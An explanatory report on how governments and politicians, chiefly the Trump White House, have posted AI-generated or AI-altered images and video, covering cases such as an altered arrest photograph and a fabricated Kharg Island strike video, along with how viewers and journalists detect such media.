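# AI-generated images and video from public officials, and how audiences learn to detect them

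## What synthetic media is and why an official source changes the problem

Governments, ministers and legislators now publish pictures and videos made or altered with generative AI. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of a protester's arrest that had been altered, probably with AI, to show her sobbing. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* compared it with the original, in which her expression was calm. Seven months later President Donald Trump posted two videos of explosions engulfing Iran's main oil terminal, on Kharg Island. *Trump vows to hit Iran hard after first exchanges of fire* (Hafezi and Lawder, 2026) reported that both videos were AI-generated and that no such attack had taken place.

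In both cases the posts came from a real government account that had not been hacked, which sets them apart from most fakes. People often start checking whether an online picture is real by looking at who posted it, and here that check only confirms that the account is real.

Synthetic media means images, audio or video that generative AI has generated or materially altered. Changing a face in a photograph is a material alteration, but cropping or brightening it is not, because the photograph still records the same scene. A deepfake is realistic synthetic media that shows a real person or event falsely, and much political AI material falls outside that definition. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which draws examples from India and Taiwan, uses "soft fakes" for humorous or flattering portrayals, and describes Indian influencers who superimposed the prime minister onto a video of a dancing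 rapper. It uses "auth fakes" for portrayals that the subject authorised, as some Indian candidates did. Generated pictures that officials post of themselves are auth fakes. The officials have consented to these pictures, but a viewer can still form a false belief from them.

### How the tools make a picture

Text-to-image tools make pictures from written descriptions, and many use a diffusion model. To train one, developers add random noise to a huge collection of captioned pictures and have the model learn to estimate that noise so that it can be subtracted. To make a new picture, the tool starts with pure noise and runs the model many times. Each pass removes a little noise and steers what remains towards the description. Most tools do this on a compressed version of the picture to save computing, and a decoder then expands the result into pixels. The output looks like a photograph because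 the model learned from photographs, even though the scene was never in front of a camera.

Editing begins with a real picture. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) describes how a method called inpainting works. The user marks a region and usually describes what should appear there. An encoder compresses the whole photograph, the model fills the marked region to fit its surroundings, and a decoder rebuilds the picture. Because the decoder redraws everything, pixels outside the marked region also shift slightly, although some tools then put the original pixels back. With chat assistants, the user often types a request without marking a region, and the system regenerates the entire image. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) describes this full regeneration as often the default in such interfaces.

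An image-to-video tool takes a still picture, real or generated, and a line of text describing what should move. The picture typically becomes the opening frame, and the model generates the later frames together so that objects keep their shape and place from one frame to the next. A real aerial photograph of a harbour can become the start of a clip in which the harbour burns.

Edits of real photographs are harder to notice than full inventions because nearly everything in them is real. A mistake in the hands, lettering, shadows or uniforms can give away a fully generated scene, but when someone changes only a face in a photograph, only the face can contain such mistakes. Outside knowledge is little help either, since the arrest in the White House photograph really happened and a viewer who looks up the story will find it confirmed.

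*Detecting Localized Deepfakes* makes the same point about detection in general: partial edits are significantly harder to catch than fully synthetic images because they preserve most of the original context. Tests on people provide less direct support. Nebioglu and colleagues showed 153 people real photographs and two kinds of edited ones. Participants judged 63.8% of ordinary inpainted images correctly, but only 56.2% when everything outside the edited region was the untouched original. The study did not compare edited images with fully synthetic ones, but it suggests that people notice less when an edit disturbs less of the image. *SAGI* (2025) compared people with detection models on inpainted images and used the gap between them to argue for automated detection, because high-quality inpainting can fool people.

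### Three kinds of post

A stylised post is synthetic media whose look or content makes clear that it is not a record of events. DW's *Why does Donald Trump keep sharing AI fakes?* (2025) gives examples including a picture of Trump as pope and a video of Gaza as a beach resort. A realistic alteration is a real photograph or recording that has been changed but still looks like a record of events. The arrest photograph is one, and NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* noted that nothing on the image indicated the change. A fabricated event is a wholly generated scene that the publisher presents as real or that viewers can easily mistake for real. The Kharg Island videos are examples.

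They fit imperfectly, though. Associated Press' *Vance says Trump likes to 'switch it up' by posting AI video* (2026) described the Kharg material as a "stylized imaginary attack", which would put it closer to the pope picture. Yet in an early report, *Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'*, Stewart and Lawder (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the post was a threat or whether an attack was taking place. An AI video that Trump shared in July 2025 is also hard to classify. It opens with authentic clips of Barack Obama and other Democrats declaring that no one is above the law, then cuts to generated scenes of Obama's arrest in the Oval Office. DW judged it clearly fake, but a viewer who knew nothing of American politics might take longer to recognize that.

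Publishers can also blur the border by what they call a post. The White House called the arrest photograph a "meme". David Rand, a professor of information science at Cornell, said in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026) that the word looked like an attempt to cast the picture as a joke, like the administration's earlier cartoons. In the same article, the Republican consultant Zach Henry, who generally praised the White House's social media work, said that people who are "terminally online" would recognise the meme at once, while their grandparents might not, because it looks real. Henry was describing how such posts spread, but his observation is also a good reason to classify a post by what an ordinary viewer can see in it, and to give little weight to what its publisher calls it after people complain.

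### What an official source adds

Viewers treat the source of a picture as evidence about the picture, and with an official account they have good grounds to. In March 2026, Trump used Truth Social, his own social network, to announce a real American strike on military targets on Kharg Island (Reuters, *US attacks Iran's Kharg Island, Trump says*, 2026). Hours later he released footage of the bombing (ANI, *"Iran totally defeated," says Trump*, 2026). According to the Associated Press, virtually all of Trump's announcements on military action appear on his Truth Social account. That record, which an anonymous account lacks, gave viewers good reason to believe what it posted about Kharg Island in August, but those who did were wrong.

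Editors can ignore a fake from an unknown account, and usually should, but they can hardly ignore a president's post, which is news whether or not it is true. Journalists therefore have to verify it while the story is already running, even when the material turns out to be genuine. On 30 March 2026 Trump posted, with no caption, night footage of explosions and a mushroom cloud. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Bunker-buster bombs in Isfahan* describes how the verification desk checked it. The desk searched for older uses of the clip and found none. It compared the scene with other videos from the Iranian city of Isfahan, and found that an account on X had shared a sharper copy almost 50 minutes before the president did. An unnamed official confirmed to the *Wall Street Journal* that the clip showed the American strikes. The footage was real, although an eyewitness had probably filmed it. The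 desk observed that news organisations would traditionally have treated a president's release as confirmation in itself.

Foreign governments also read these accounts and may act on them. Iran called the Kharg post "laughable", Hafezi and Lawder report, and could easily check whether its own oil terminal was on fire. But the United States and Iran had exchanged fire only hours before. A government with worse information, or an oil trader with none, would have had to decide whether the US president was describing a real attack.

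An official account also has the government's money and powers behind it. The federal government was prosecuting the woman whose altered photograph it published, and her lawyer told CBS News that this was prejudicing the potential jury pool. It is hard to know whether it did, but an anonymous prankster with the same software could not also have brought the charges. Michael Spikes, a media literacy researcher at Northwestern University, told Huamani that people should be able to trust government information because government has "a responsibility" to make it accurate.

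### Whose account is it?

A politician may post from a public body's account (such as that of the White House, a ministry or a police force), a personal account, or a party or campaign account used to win elections. "Official account" covers the public body's account, and also an office-holder's personal account when they use it for public business.

The US House of Representatives separates members' official social media accounts from their campaign and personal ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Media in the House of Representatives* explains that an account a member or the member's office sets up for representational or legislative work is an official resource, as is staff time. Its content must relate to the member's official duties. Members may also keep campaign or personal accounts, but the House Ethics Committee's ethics manual bars the use of official resources for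 campaigns. Guidance from the House Ethics Committee (2025) also bars a member's official social media accounts from referring or linking to any campaign website.

Most of the difficulty in deciding whether a post is official comes from personal accounts. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lindke v. Freed* (2024). James Freed, the city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, ran a Facebook page that mixed family pictures with city news, and blocked a resident who criticised the city's handling of the pandemic. The Court held unanimously that an official's posts about the job count as the State's speech only if the official had actual authority to speak for the State on the matter and purported to use that authority in the post. Had Freed labelled the page as personal, the Court would have strongly presumed that every post on it was personal. Without a label, judges have to examine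 the content and function of each post in question. A post is official if it expressly invokes state authority to announce something not available elsewhere, but is more likely personal if it repeats available information. *Social Media for Public Officials 2.0*, a Knight Institute guide for office-holders, warns that evidence of official use can overcome the presumption created by a "personal" label.

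*Lindke* is about blocking and deleting comments, and it sets no standard of accuracy for what officials post. But it shows that a post can look official to everybody who reads it and still be private speech in law. The Court considers authority first, and says that an official appearance cannot make up for a lack of it. Viewers judge by the job title and the profile picture, because those are what they can see. Freed's picture showed him in a suit with a city lapel pin.

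Campaign accounts fall under different rules again. Nearly half of US states prohibit "materially deceptive" AI content in elections or require its disclosure, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026). The study covered websites, X accounts and emails from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. Incumbents' campaigns produced significantly less AI content than challengers' did, but the study did not cover what incumbents' offices put out, so this result is not evidence of restraint in office.

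### Hits, false alarms and guessing

Claims about how well people spot synthetic media depend on a few measures. Suppose a viewer sees five synthetic pictures and five genuine ones, and must label each as synthetic or genuine. The hit rate is the share of synthetic pictures that the viewer labels synthetic. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine pictures that the viewer labels synthetic. Accuracy is the share of all ten pictures that the viewer labels correctly, and chance is the average score from guessing.

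| Viewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 4 of 5 synthetic pictures, wrongly doubts 2 of 5 genuine ones | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Calls everything synthetic | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Calls everything genuine | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin, on average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A viewer who cannot tell synthetic pictures from genuine ones can therefore have a perfect hit rate. Accuracy can also mislead when there are many more pictures of one kind than the other. If only one of the ten pictures were synthetic, a viewer who called them all genuine would be 90% accurate but miss the synthetic one.

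Someone guessing on a ten-image real-or-fake quiz gets seven or more right about 17% of the time, so a single result means little and researchers pool results from many people. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 users complete 233 sessions of 20 deliberately difficult images each. Average accuracy was 54%, or roughly eleven right per session, compared with ten expected from guessing.

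False alarms deserve as much attention as correct detections, because people who know they are being tested become suspicious. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants initially called images fake 63% of the time, and the bias shrank after a few images. Someone equally suspicious of a president's account would have a fair chance of recognizing the Kharg videos as fake, but might well have dismissed the real bombing of Isfahan too.

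## How officials in the United States have used generated images and video

Most of the AI posts by American officials that journalists have described are stylised. According to Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, President Trump's Truth Social account has shown him conducting an orchestra, wearing a crown, and piloting a jet that dumps excrement on protesters. The White House's X account has shown him as a Jedi. After Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised his financial support for Argentina's president, the same account posted a picture of her in tears, dressed as Madonna in the film *Evita*. Few viewers could have mistaken these posts for news footage. The arrest photograph and the Kharg Island video looked like records of events, but officials answered questions about them much as they had about the stylised posts.

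### How many posts there are

Tuquero found AI content in 36 posts on Trump's account between the inauguration in January 2025 and late October. Of these, 21 promoted or sensationalised Trump and his administration, 12 degraded his opponents, and three made a point about an issue. One of the three, shared while critics were attacking Trump for accepting a luxury jet from Qatar, showed the Statue of Liberty with a sign around its neck reading "gift from a foreign nation". The White House's X account shared at least 14 posts with AI content over the same period.

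The most widely shared of the 36 was a video from 29 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. It added a sombrero and a handlebar moustache to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, and made Senator Chuck Schumer appear to say that nobody likes Democrats. Users reshared it 19,400 times on Truth Social.

*How Trump Is Using Fake Imagery* (2025), published by The New York Times in the same month as Tuquero's article, gives a larger total of 62. The newspaper started counting in late 2022, more than two years before Trump returned to office, which probably explains most of the gap between the two totals. The figure was still circulating in June 2026, though by then it was eight months out of date and left out a busy period.

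In a more recent count, the Financial Times found at least 75 AI posts on Trump's account from January through the third week of May 2026, in an article that The Irish Times (2026) also carried. Mediaite's *Trump Has Averaged a Whopping 19 Truth Social Posts a Day* (2026) reports that 57 of these came in the first three weeks of May and eight in April, which leaves ten for January through March. The Financial Times described its method as conservative and likely to undercount.

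| Who counted | Account | Period | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Trump, Truth Social | Late 2022 to October 2025 | At least 62 |
| Tuquero | Trump, Truth Social | January to October 2025 | 36 |
| Tuquero | White House, X | January to October 2025 | At least 14 |
| Financial Times, in The Irish Times | Trump, Truth Social | January to the third week of May 2026 | At least 75 |

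Trump's account had published more than 2,700 posts in 2026 by the time of the Financial Times count, and less than 3% of them were AI posts. The share was much higher in May, when the account published 57 AI posts in three weeks. At the year's average of 19 posts a day, that would be about one post in seven.

None of the counts separates posts that could deceive people from posts that could not, so a picture of Trump in a crown adds as much to the total as a realistic video of a bombing that never happened. The totals are good evidence that Trump and his staff have made AI imagery a routine part of presidential communication, but they don't measure how often the public is at risk of believing something false.

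On one Saturday in May, Trump's account published 16 posts in 90 minutes, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump, 79, Unloads Avalanche of AI Slop in Truth Social Spiral*. Nine had AI imagery, including exploding Iranian drones, a sunken Iranian navy and several mock-ups of a cage fight on the White House lawn. By June the account had also shown extraterrestrials in handcuffs and a missile command centre in orbit. Analysts quoted in AFP's *'Strategic distraction?' Trump ramps up AI memes ahead of midterms* (2026) saw an effort to dominate public attention before the November elections.

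### Real people in invented scenes

Some posts are harder to classify because they show recognisable people in scenes that look filmed. On 20 July 2025, Trump's account posted a generated video of Barack Obama being arrested. About an hour later it shared a picture of men in suits standing handcuffed in front of the Capitol with their backs to the camera. Three days later, Trump announced three executive orders on AI.

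Obama's arrest would have been the biggest story in the country, so a doubtful viewer could check any news site. Fake videos of less newsworthy events are harder to rule out. In September 2025 Trump's account shared, and later deleted, a fake Fox News segment in which he promoted "medbeds", nonexistent beds that a long-running conspiracy theory claims can cure diseases. Late in 2025, during a run of posts about Somali immigrants, the account shared what TIME described as an apparent AI video of Elon Musk discussing the Somali community in Minnesota and allegations of fraud. Musk often comments on politics, so viewers have little reason to check whether such a video is real.

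### The arrest photograph

On 18 January 2026, demonstrators protested during a service at Cities Church in St Paul, Minnesota, where a local officer of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) apparently serves as a pastor. Earlier that month, an ICE officer had shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and former president of the Minneapolis branch of the NAACP, helped lead the protest. The authorities arrested her on 22 January.

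That morning Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, posted a photograph of the arrest on X. About 30 minutes later the White House posted a version altered to show tears running down Levy Armstrong's face. In text on the image, the White House called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of "orchestrating church riots". Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered version.

For *White House Doctored Photo With AI*, The Intercept used image search tools to trace both pictures. It found the earliest copies of the original in two posts by Noem and the earliest copy of the altered version on the White House's account. Trump's account often shares things that supporters have made, but the White House seems to have published this image first. Somebody there either altered the photograph or received the altered version privately and decided to publish it.

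Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, told The Intercept that he was at the arrest and that she was "calm, rational, and dignified". Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that someone had probably used AI, though the method was unclear. Google's tool for finding its own watermarks gave conflicting results. Many people on X had already replied that the picture looked manipulated, and The Intercept had published its article by late afternoon.

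People discovered the alteration quickly, largely because Noem, a cabinet secretary, had published the original. Anyone could compare the two pictures and see that only the face differed. If Noem had posted nothing, sceptics would have had only a defence lawyer's word, an expert's opinion and their own suspicions about the tears to challenge a White House picture of a real arrest.

When CBS News asked whether the photograph was altered, the White House press office sent a link to a post on X by Kaelan Dorr, its deputy communications director. Dorr complained about people who "reflexively defend perpetrators of heinous crimes", then wrote, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." Levy Armstrong had been under arrest for less than a day, and no court had convicted her. Abigail Jackson, a deputy press secretary, also shared a post mocking the criticism, Huamani reported.

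NOTUS described this response as an admission in its headline. In a sense it was one, since calling the picture a meme implied that it was not a straight news photograph. But the admission was very limited, because Dorr did not say who had changed the picture, with what software, or why, and expressed no regret.

Dorr was also reusing the slogan "The memes will continue". Tuquero records that the White House had posted it on 20 July 2025, nine days after announcing that "nowhere in the Constitution does it say we can't post banger memes". Officials had written the slogan to defend jokes and cartoons. Six months later, Dorr used it for a realistically altered photograph of a criminal defendant.

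### The Kharg Island video

The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran, on and off, since 28 February 2026. Before the war Kharg Island handled about 90% of Iran's oil exports. Trump had already announced real attacks on it more than once. After the March strikes he said he had spared the oil infrastructure "for reasons of decency". BreakingNews.ie quoted him as saying he would reconsider immediately if Iran or anyone else interfered with ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz. In July he told reporters at a NATO summit, "We attacked Kharg Island last night, knocked out a piece", and said he had ordered the military to leave the oil pipes alone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says US attacked Kharg Island and threatens takeover* (2026).

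On 26 July, two days into a pause in the fighting, Trump posted an AI-generated image of aircraft and ships bombing Kharg Island under the headline "Attack on Kharg". Ben Ari (2026), in *Trump releases AI images of attack on Kharg*, describes a companion picture in which Trump stands on an Iranian tanker with an American flag, headed "It's our oil tanker now!" A later version added people jumping overboard dressed as Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement allied with Iran. The pictures were more or less posters, and anyone who saw them together would have understood that.

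On Sunday 30 August, American forces struck two rocket launchers on Larak Island, in the Strait of Hormuz. Toropin, Anna and Finley (2026) reported in *US strikes Iranian rocket launchers on the Strait of Hormuz* that it was their first military action in a month. A spokesman for US Central Command said Iranian forces had been preparing to launch rockets carrying sea mines into the strait. Iran responded by firing missiles at American bases in Jordan.

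Trump posted a video on Truth Social at 10:18 that evening, Eastern time, according to Outside the Beltway's *Trump's Controversial AI Video* (2026). It was shortly before six on Monday morning in Tehran. The caption read "Kharg Island being blown to smithereens!!! President DJT". Washington Examiner's *Trump posts video of 'Kharg Island being blown to smithereens'* described a view from inside some sort of American aircraft, past the back of a pilot's head, of explosions tearing through an industrial site. Trump gave no further details, and the post did not label the footage as synthetic.

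People who had followed the war closely had, if anything, more reason to believe the post than those who had not. Trump had said that interference with shipping would make him reconsider sparing Kharg's oil facilities, and the American military had just accused Iran of preparing to mine the strait. Now the president appeared to be showing those facilities on fire, on the account where he announces real strikes. The main discrepancy was the location. NPR's *Attacks flare between the U.S. and Iran after a monthlong pause* pointed out that Larak is 410 miles from Kharg, but few readers would know that, and an American strike on one island would not rule out a strike on the other.

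News organisations had to publish before they knew whether the attack was real. Reuters asked the White House and the Defense Department for comment outside business hours and got no immediate reply. Stewart and Lawder reported that AI-detection software had rated the clip most likely synthetic, and that there was still no evidence of an attack several hours after the post. The Korea Times' *Trump says Iran's Kharg is being 'blown to smithereens'* (2026) conveyed the doubt less clearly in its headline. It attributed the claim to the president and added that he gave no details. This was accurate and is the normal way to report a head of state's announcement, but a reader skimming the headlines would have thought Kharg was probably burning.

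The clearest early denial came from Hamid Bovard, who runs Iran's state oil company. He ridiculed the post and described conditions on the island as calm. Bovard told an Iranian news agency that oil operations had not stopped "even for a moment", according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran says Kharg oil hub remains operational after Trump AI video* (2026). For a time, the best on-the-record information about an alleged American attack came from the government that America was fighting, which had a strong reason to play down a successful strike.

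A US denial followed, though accounts of it make it sound firmer than it was. Walker (2026), in *Trump Shares AI Video*, wrote that the Defense Department "was forced to correct" the president. Walker's only cited evidence is an unnamed US official, quoted in *The Independent*, who said that no such attack took place. The official was right, but an anonymous statement is much weaker than a Pentagon spokesman publicly contradicting the president. Walker also thought it unclear at first whether Trump believed the video was real.

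Vance gave reporters the administration's explanation on Monday before a flight to Michigan. He said that Trump "likes to switch it up on social media a little bit" and would be the first to say that he "doesn't make announcements about military actions on social media", but was sending a message to the Iranians. The Associated Press called the remark puzzling. Trump had in fact used Truth Social to announce the March raid on the same island. Vance did not claim that the attack had happened, but he did not call the post a mistake either. Hafezi and Lawder reported that Trump promised that same day a real response to Iran's missiles, saying, "We're going to hit them hard."

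Lead Stories' *Trump DID Make Post On Truth Social About Kharg Island* (2026) examined a screenshot of the post that was circulating on X, because people could reasonably suspect that the screenshot was fake. It found that Trump had made the post, but that the video was not genuine.

### Who makes the pictures

Trump rarely claims to have made the generated images and video he posts. His account and the White House's both posted the picture of him as pope less than two weeks after Pope Francis died. When a reporter asked about it, he said "Somebody did it in fun" and that he had nothing to do with it. That may well be true. Michigan Public's *Trump's Truth Social lays bare narrow obsessions of an extremely online president* (2026) found that reshared social media material was the largest category of his posts in the first four months of 2026, at just under a quarter. Near the end of his first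 term, the videos he posted came mostly from Fox News, similar outlets or the White House. Now he can draw on a large supply of clips from TikTok and Instagram, many made by amateurs or with AI. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, notes that he has repeatedly promoted videos from the "Dilley meme team", a group of supporters who were already making material for him in 2023.

An aide helps President Trump generate his posts, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Raw Story. The Journal counted more than 8,800 posts since January 2025, including 55 in under three hours on one Monday night. When an AI post goes wrong, blame can fall on an anonymous creator, the aide who queued it or the president who approved it, but viewers can see only whose account it is on.

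The Department of Homeland Security, which has posted AI images since at least the summer of 2025, buys commercial AI tools. In January 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the department's inventory of its AI systems lists Google's Veo 3 video generator and Adobe Firefly for editing images, video and other public affairs material, with an estimated 100 to 1,000 licences. The licences do not show that staff used either tool for a particular post, but they allow the department to make its own material without relying on supporters.

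### Democratic offices

Democrats have posted generated images too. In August 2025 the press office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, began imitating Trump's posts on X, with capital letters, boasts and generated pictures. One picture put Newsom's face on Mount Rushmore. Another showed the musician Kid Rock, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and a winged Hulk Hogan praying over him. Newsom said he was following Trump's example, and suggested that anyone who disliked his posts should worry more about the president's.

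The account belongs to a public office, so its posts are official in the same sense as the White House's. They are also plainly stylised, and they only work if readers notice the imitation. Newsom's Mount Rushmore is acceptable by any standard that excuses Trump's crown. If public offices should not spend time and staff on such posts at all, then both are unacceptable, and the fact that Trump started it is a weak defence of Newsom's.

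The closer parallel to the arrest photograph is a picture that Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois displayed in the Senate. Federal officers shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis on 24 January 2026, two days after Levy Armstrong's arrest. Supporters of both sides were soon sharing AI-edited pictures of the Minneapolis shootings, including the one Durbin displayed. Somebody had used AI to sharpen a blurred frame from a bystander's video of the moments before Pretti's death, and the edited picture showed one of the officers without a head. Durbin's office said that staff had used a widely circulated picture without realising that it had been edited, and that they regretted the mistake.

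Sharpening an image with AI can be as harmful as adding tears, though it sounds more innocent. An AI enhancer cannot recover detail the camera didn't record, so it invents plausible detail. In a disputed shooting, the invented details may be the ones people are arguing about, such as what someone was holding or where someone was looking.

Durbin's staff copied an altered image from the internet and expressed regret once they learned it had been altered, whereas the White House was apparently the first to publish its image and promised more. But Senate viewers had no better way to spot the alteration than readers of the White House's feed, and a statement of regret the next day does not reach everyone who saw the picture.

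The parties do not appear to post AI material equally often. NBC News' *On Truth Social, Trump has embraced AI media to attack foes* judged that few if any politicians were more prolific than Trump. That seems right, although the published totals cover only Trump and the White House, and nobody has counted governors' and senators' posts in the same way. Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor at UCLA, told Huamani that when the White House shares unlabelled synthetic content, it gives others in power permission to do the same, a point Newsom more or less made himself.

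### Is it just a meme?

The best defence of these posts is that they are caricature, which nobody expects to be accurate. Cartoonists have long drawn presidents as kings and opponents as animals. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Financial Times that Trump's AI imagery is "an extension of his verbal rhetoric", which glorifies him and denigrates those he opposes. Jamieson was not defending the imagery, but her description suggests a defence. If a picture of Trump in a crown conveys only what he would have said about himself at a rally, it deceives only people whom the rally would also have deceived. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made a similar argument about the video of the jet and the protesters. He said that the president was using satire to make a point, and was arguably the most effective person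 ever to do so on social media.

Officials who want to reach people who never read press releases also have a legitimate, practical reason to try something funnier. Politicians compete for attention with everything else on a phone, and people will scroll past a dull statement about deportation policy. Zach Henry, the Republican consultant, told Huamani that the White House uses AI-generated images to engage the part of Trump's base that spends a lot of time online, and that fierce reactions from critics help a post spread.

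"It was a joke" is a good answer to the charge of deception for the images of the crown, the Jedi costume and Mount Rushmore. It is a weaker answer when the joke includes a factual claim. The video of Jeffries in a sombrero also included the talking point that Democrats had shut down the government to give free healthcare to immigrants in the country illegally, a claim PolitiFact had found false. Viewers could recognize at once that the sombrero was fake and still believe the claim.

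A post can anger people even when they can tell it is fake. In February 2026 Trump's account shared a video that briefly showed Barack and Michelle Obama's faces on the bodies of apes. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, first defended it as an internet meme and dismissed the complaints as fake outrage. Some Republican senators also objected. Within about half a day the post was gone and the White House was blaming a staff member.

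Realistic material works as a joke only if the audience knows it is one. Katherine Ognyanova, a communication researcher at Rutgers University, told Tuquero that the videos "make a splash", and that if anyone asks, the president gets to say they were a joke. The fake Fox News segment on medbeds fits this description. When a reporter asked what Trump was trying to communicate, Leavitt answered that he likes to share memes and videos and to repost things he sees. Her answer explains how the clip might have reached his account, but she did not identify a joke in it, and a sick person who believed in the beds would not have seen one.

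The arrest photograph is harder to defend than any of these. The White House had published cartoons of arrested immigrants before, so it could have published a drawing of Levy Armstrong sobbing. Critics might have called that cruel, but they could not have called it false. Viewers expect a photograph to show what happened in front of the camera. To get the joke, they would have had to know that she had not cried, and the easiest way to know that was to have seen Noem's post in the previous half hour. Henry, explaining why the picture worked, said that grandparents who miss the meme ask their children or grandchildren about it. By his account, then, some of the picture's reach came from people who were confused by it.

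Vance said that the Kharg video sent a message, which is a more serious defence than calling it a joke. Governments threaten each other all the time, and a threat that works can spare both sides a battle. A picture of a burning oil terminal is vivid, costs nothing and kills nobody. Trump's supporters read his July image this way. Hannity Staff's *Trump Posts "Strike on Kharg" Image Targeting Iran's Oil Lifeline* (2026), on the website of the Fox News host Sean Hannity, described it as reviving pressure on Iran during a pause in American attacks. Ben Ari, writing for an Israeli outlet, also took it to mean that military action was still an option. Three days later the United States carried out a heavy wave of strikes on Iranian military targets, so Iran would have been unwise to treat the image as an empty threat.

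The July image worked as a threat without anyone having to believe that the attack had occurred, because a threat is about something that has not happened yet. The August caption described an attack in progress, which Iran could check for itself. The people it could have fooled were Americans, allied governments, journalists and oil traders, whom the United States had no reason to threaten.

Nothing in Vance's explanation required the deception. The same video, labeled as AI-generated and captioned "This is what happens next," would have sent Tehran the same message. The confusion may itself have been the message, because an unpredictable opponent is frightening. But Iran's public response was ridicule, and a president who wants his threats to frighten people needs them to believe him when he describes what his forces are doing.

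## How governments, ministers and police elsewhere have used synthetic media

Officials outside Washington have used the same tools for a wider range of purposes. Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced an AI-generated spokesperson and disclosed that she was not real. A police department in Maine unknowingly published a false photograph of evidence. In Hungary, the governing party and its allies filled an election campaign with invented scenes, many of them about the opposition leader. In the Netherlands, journalists reported that two members of parliament were secretly running a Facebook page that carried fake pictures of a rival. Most of the Hungarian and Dutch material came from parties and individual politicians, so no ministry or police chief was accountable for it.

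### An announced spokesperson

On 1 May 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry presented Victoria Shi, an AI-generated woman in a dark suit who gestures and moves her head as she reads consular news. Her likeness and voice come from Rosalie Nombre, a singer and former contestant on Ukraine's version of *The Bachelor*, who took part without pay, the Kyiv Post reported. AI supplies only the visual part. The ministry said the statements would be "written and verified by real people", according to Panorama.am's *Ukraine unveils world's first AI-generated foreign ministry spokesperson* (2024), which relayed a Guardian report. Dmytro Kuleba, then the foreign minister, said Shi would save time and money and let real diplomats spend more of their day helping citizens, according to Rubryka's *Ukrainian foreign ministry introduces AI-powered digital person for consular media announcements* (2024).

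The ministry planned for forgeries from the start. Each genuine video has a QR code that opens the text of the same statement on the ministry's website. According to the Odessa Journal, the ministry does not consider a video authentic if it has no code or if the code leads to any other site. Viewers can therefore check the words on the ministry's website instead of having to judge the face.

A forger can still copy a real code onto a fake video, and the link will open a genuine ministry page about something else. Viewers will notice only if they read that page and compare it with what Shi says in the video. Journalists might do that, but most people watching a notice about consular services probably won't.

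Still, Shi seems unlikely to harm anyone. She reads a text and does not appear to witness anything, so even a viewer who mistook her for a human would get correct information. The ministry also kept a human spokesperson for its other business.

### A badge on a drugs photograph

On 24 June 2025 police in Westbrook, Maine, raided a home and seized drugs including methamphetamine and fentanyl. An officer asked ChatGPT to add the department's badge to a photograph of the haul, the Sun Journal reported. ChatGPT added the badge but also changed much of the rest of the image, turning English words on the packaging into gibberish and obscuring or removing some items. Captain Steven Goldberg said nobody in the department knew ChatGPT could change a picture like this.

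The department posted the picture on its Facebook page at seven on Sunday evening, according to Reed's *Police department apologizes for sharing AI-altered photo of seized drugs*. Many of the hundreds of people who commented pointed to the malformed lettering. Shortly before eleven on Tuesday morning, the department posted a denial, saying that the packaging was probably foreign and that whoever made it might have used AI to produce a knock-off. Then the officer showed Goldberg the original photograph, and they saw the differences. At about one, the department published the original with an explanation, and it appeared to have deleted both earlier posts.

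The denial was a worse mistake than the edit. The police had the original photograph and the drugs, and could have checked either. Instead they explained the gibberish in a way that fitted what they already believed about drug packaging. "Clearly, we should have looked further into the shared image," the department said in a statement that The Maine Wire (2025) quoted.

The department also apologised. Police Magazine quotes it as saying "it was never our intent to alter the image of the evidence". It invited news organisations to come in and look for themselves, and Goldberg said the department would stop using AI for social media posts.

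The altered picture probably did little damage, since the raid was real and the police still had the evidence. But it spread beyond Facebook, and The Maine Wire, which had not used it, noted that other outlets appeared to have done so. The police had also arrested six people at the house, and a tool that can remove objects from a picture of the evidence against them can add objects just as easily.

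### Illustration and satire

Some official AI pictures are only decoration. In June 2026 an official in Russia's Altai region drew criticism for presenting a report with AI-generated slides that included an American flag and a boy with three legs, according to Аргументы и Факты's *На Алтае чиновника раскритиковали за ИИ-изображение мальчика с тремя ногами* (2026). Officials have long used stock photographs in slides, and viewers don't assume that the family pictured lives in the district. The image of the boy was embarrassing because it suggested that nobody had checked the slides, but it didn't mislead anyone about Altai.

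In September 2026, after the summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in India, the Russian embassy in South Africa posted what looked like a selfie of Vladimir Putin with nine other leaders. The post appeared on Instagram and X with the caption "#BRICS is a Superpower". In *Russian embassy's Putin selfie is an AI-generated fake*, Summers checked the faces against the official guest list. The picture included Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and the president of the United Arab Emirates, neither of whom had attended. OpenAI's verification tool then confirmed that the company's software had made the image.

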